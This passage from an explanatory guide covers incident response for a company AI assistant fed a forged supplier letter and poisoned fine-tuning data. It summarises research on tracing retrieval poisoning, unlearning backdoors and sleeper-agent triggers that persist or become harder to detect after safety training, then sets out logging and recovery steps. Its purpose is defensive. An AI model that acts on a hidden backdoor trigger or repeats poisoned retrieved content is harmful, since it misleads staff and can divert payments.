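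These methods start from an answer that someone already suspects. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for planted documents without knowing the wrong answer, so it could help find a forged letter that nobody has noticed yet. In the paper's own comparison, TRACE detected planted documents better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

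### Removing what a model has learned

The pump maker can delete a forged letter in minutes, but it also has to remove the letter's passages from the search index, along with any copies, saved answers and stored memories that repeat the false number. Then it should ask about Tarn's account again, because in the earlier Copilot experiments a deleted document could still affect answers.

The company can remove a false fact or a backdoor by training a new model on clean data. However, Schoepf and Foster (2024) warn in *Potion* that this fails if some poisoned examples go unidentified, because the new model learns the trigger again. Suppose an employee added 90 invented approvals to the pump maker's past decisions and reviewers found 80 of them. The other ten would go into the new model's training data. They might be too few to recreate the backdoor, but the company couldn't be sure.

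Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove the influence of particular examples without retraining it from scratch. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where the company has found only some of the poisoned data. The average loss of accuracy from unlearning was 1.41% with their method, compared with 5.68% with an earlier one.

*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success varied widely with the type of poisoning and the set-up. One method could no longer keep the classifier accurate when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. The tests assumed that the owner had already identified the poisoned data, which a company often won't have done.

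Finding a backdoor inside a language model doesn't necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some patterns of internal activity revealed the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch. However, a harmless change of language is an easy case, and the researchers knew the trigger.

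A repaired model may stop acting on the trigger but still recognise it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore measures recognition and harmful action separately, using agents trained to announce the trigger before they act. A company that tested only for the harmful action could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, although a more specialised kind did improve removal in the models tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against bad behaviour made backdoors harder to detect. The pump maker's safest choice is probably to discard a suspect fine-tuned model and return to the provider's original. The AI News article *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* also describes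 discarding a flagged model as the main option.

### Why restoring a backup may not help

Suppose the forged letter entered the search index on 4 March, and the pump maker discovered it 77 days later, on 20 May, when Tarn called about its deposit. If the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days, every backup it still has contains the letter. Restoring any of them would bring the letter back, even if someone had deleted it from the live folder.

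If the letter reached the shared folder on 3 March, a backup from 2 March wouldn't contain it, or anything staff had added since the backup, such as a new inspection report. Restoring the whole backup could therefore replace poisoned data with incomplete data. It's better to compare the backup with the current folder, review the changes and restore only the affected files. The company should then rebuild the search index from the corrected documents, because a backup of the index may also contain passages from the letter.

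Likewise, an earlier version of a fine-tuned model is unaffected by the invented approvals only if the company trained it before those approvals entered the data.

### Recovering from the forged letter

The pump maker can work through the incident in this order:

1. **Limit the damage and keep the evidence.** Finance calls the bank, since it may still be able to stop a recent payment. The company suspends payments to the forged account, removes the letter from the assistant's search and saves a copy of the letter and the logs.
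2. **Fix the date of the change.** The letter reached the shared folder on 3 March and the index on 4 March, so it could have affected any search from 4 March onwards. For the old supplier list, the period starts when Tarn changed banks or when the list entered the index, whichever came later.
3. **List every answer that used the document.** Staff search the logs for the letter's passages. Suppose they find 40 answers, six of which repeat the forged number. The other 34 still need a quick check, because the letter may have pushed a useful passage out of the results. If the assistant saved any of these answers as a document or memory, staff have to trace the answers that used those too.
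4. **Find the decisions that followed.** The company matches the answers to approvals and payments. People forward answers by email, so it should also search its payment records for the forged account number.
5. **Review the decisions.** The largest and most easily reversed come first. A wrong answer doesn't always mean a wrong decision. A buyer may have chosen Tarn for its prices and audit record, in which case only the payment details need correcting.
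6. **Repair the data and test again.** After correcting the documents and rebuilding the index, staff repeat the affected questions. They also check what else arrived from the same sender, and add the questions to the nightly test.

The third step has to change for a missing document, such as the report on cracks, because no log will show that an answer used it. The company should instead list all answers about Tarn's quality given since the date the report should have been available.

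This work depends on records that the company has to start keeping before anything goes wrong:

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps the company find |
|---|---|---|
| Document history | Every version, who added it, when and by what route | The date and source of the change |
| Index history | When each passage entered and left the index | The period when it could affect answers |
| Answer log | User, time, model version, question, retrieved passages, full prompt and answer | The affected answers |
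| Memory log | What the assistant stored, when and from which answer | Later answers based on the error |
| Decision log | Each approval, payment or agent action, with a link to the answer behind it | The decisions to review |

The answer log should include the exact text of the passages, as in the system that Cui and Liu describe, because someone may later edit or delete the originals. This takes little storage, since 10,000 questions a month at 10,000 characters per prompt produce about 1.2 gigabytes of plain text a year. But the logs will contain confidential documents and some personal data, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. A 30-day limit would have erased the first seven weeks of evidence about the forged letter. People who can edit the knowledge base shouldn't be able to edit the logs.

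Some commercial assistants may not let customers see which passages went into a prompt, so the pump maker should ask about this before buying an assistant. Without an answer log, the company could still find payments to the forged account in its bank records. Purchases influenced by an old audit report would be much harder to find, because nothing in the bank records would set them apart.
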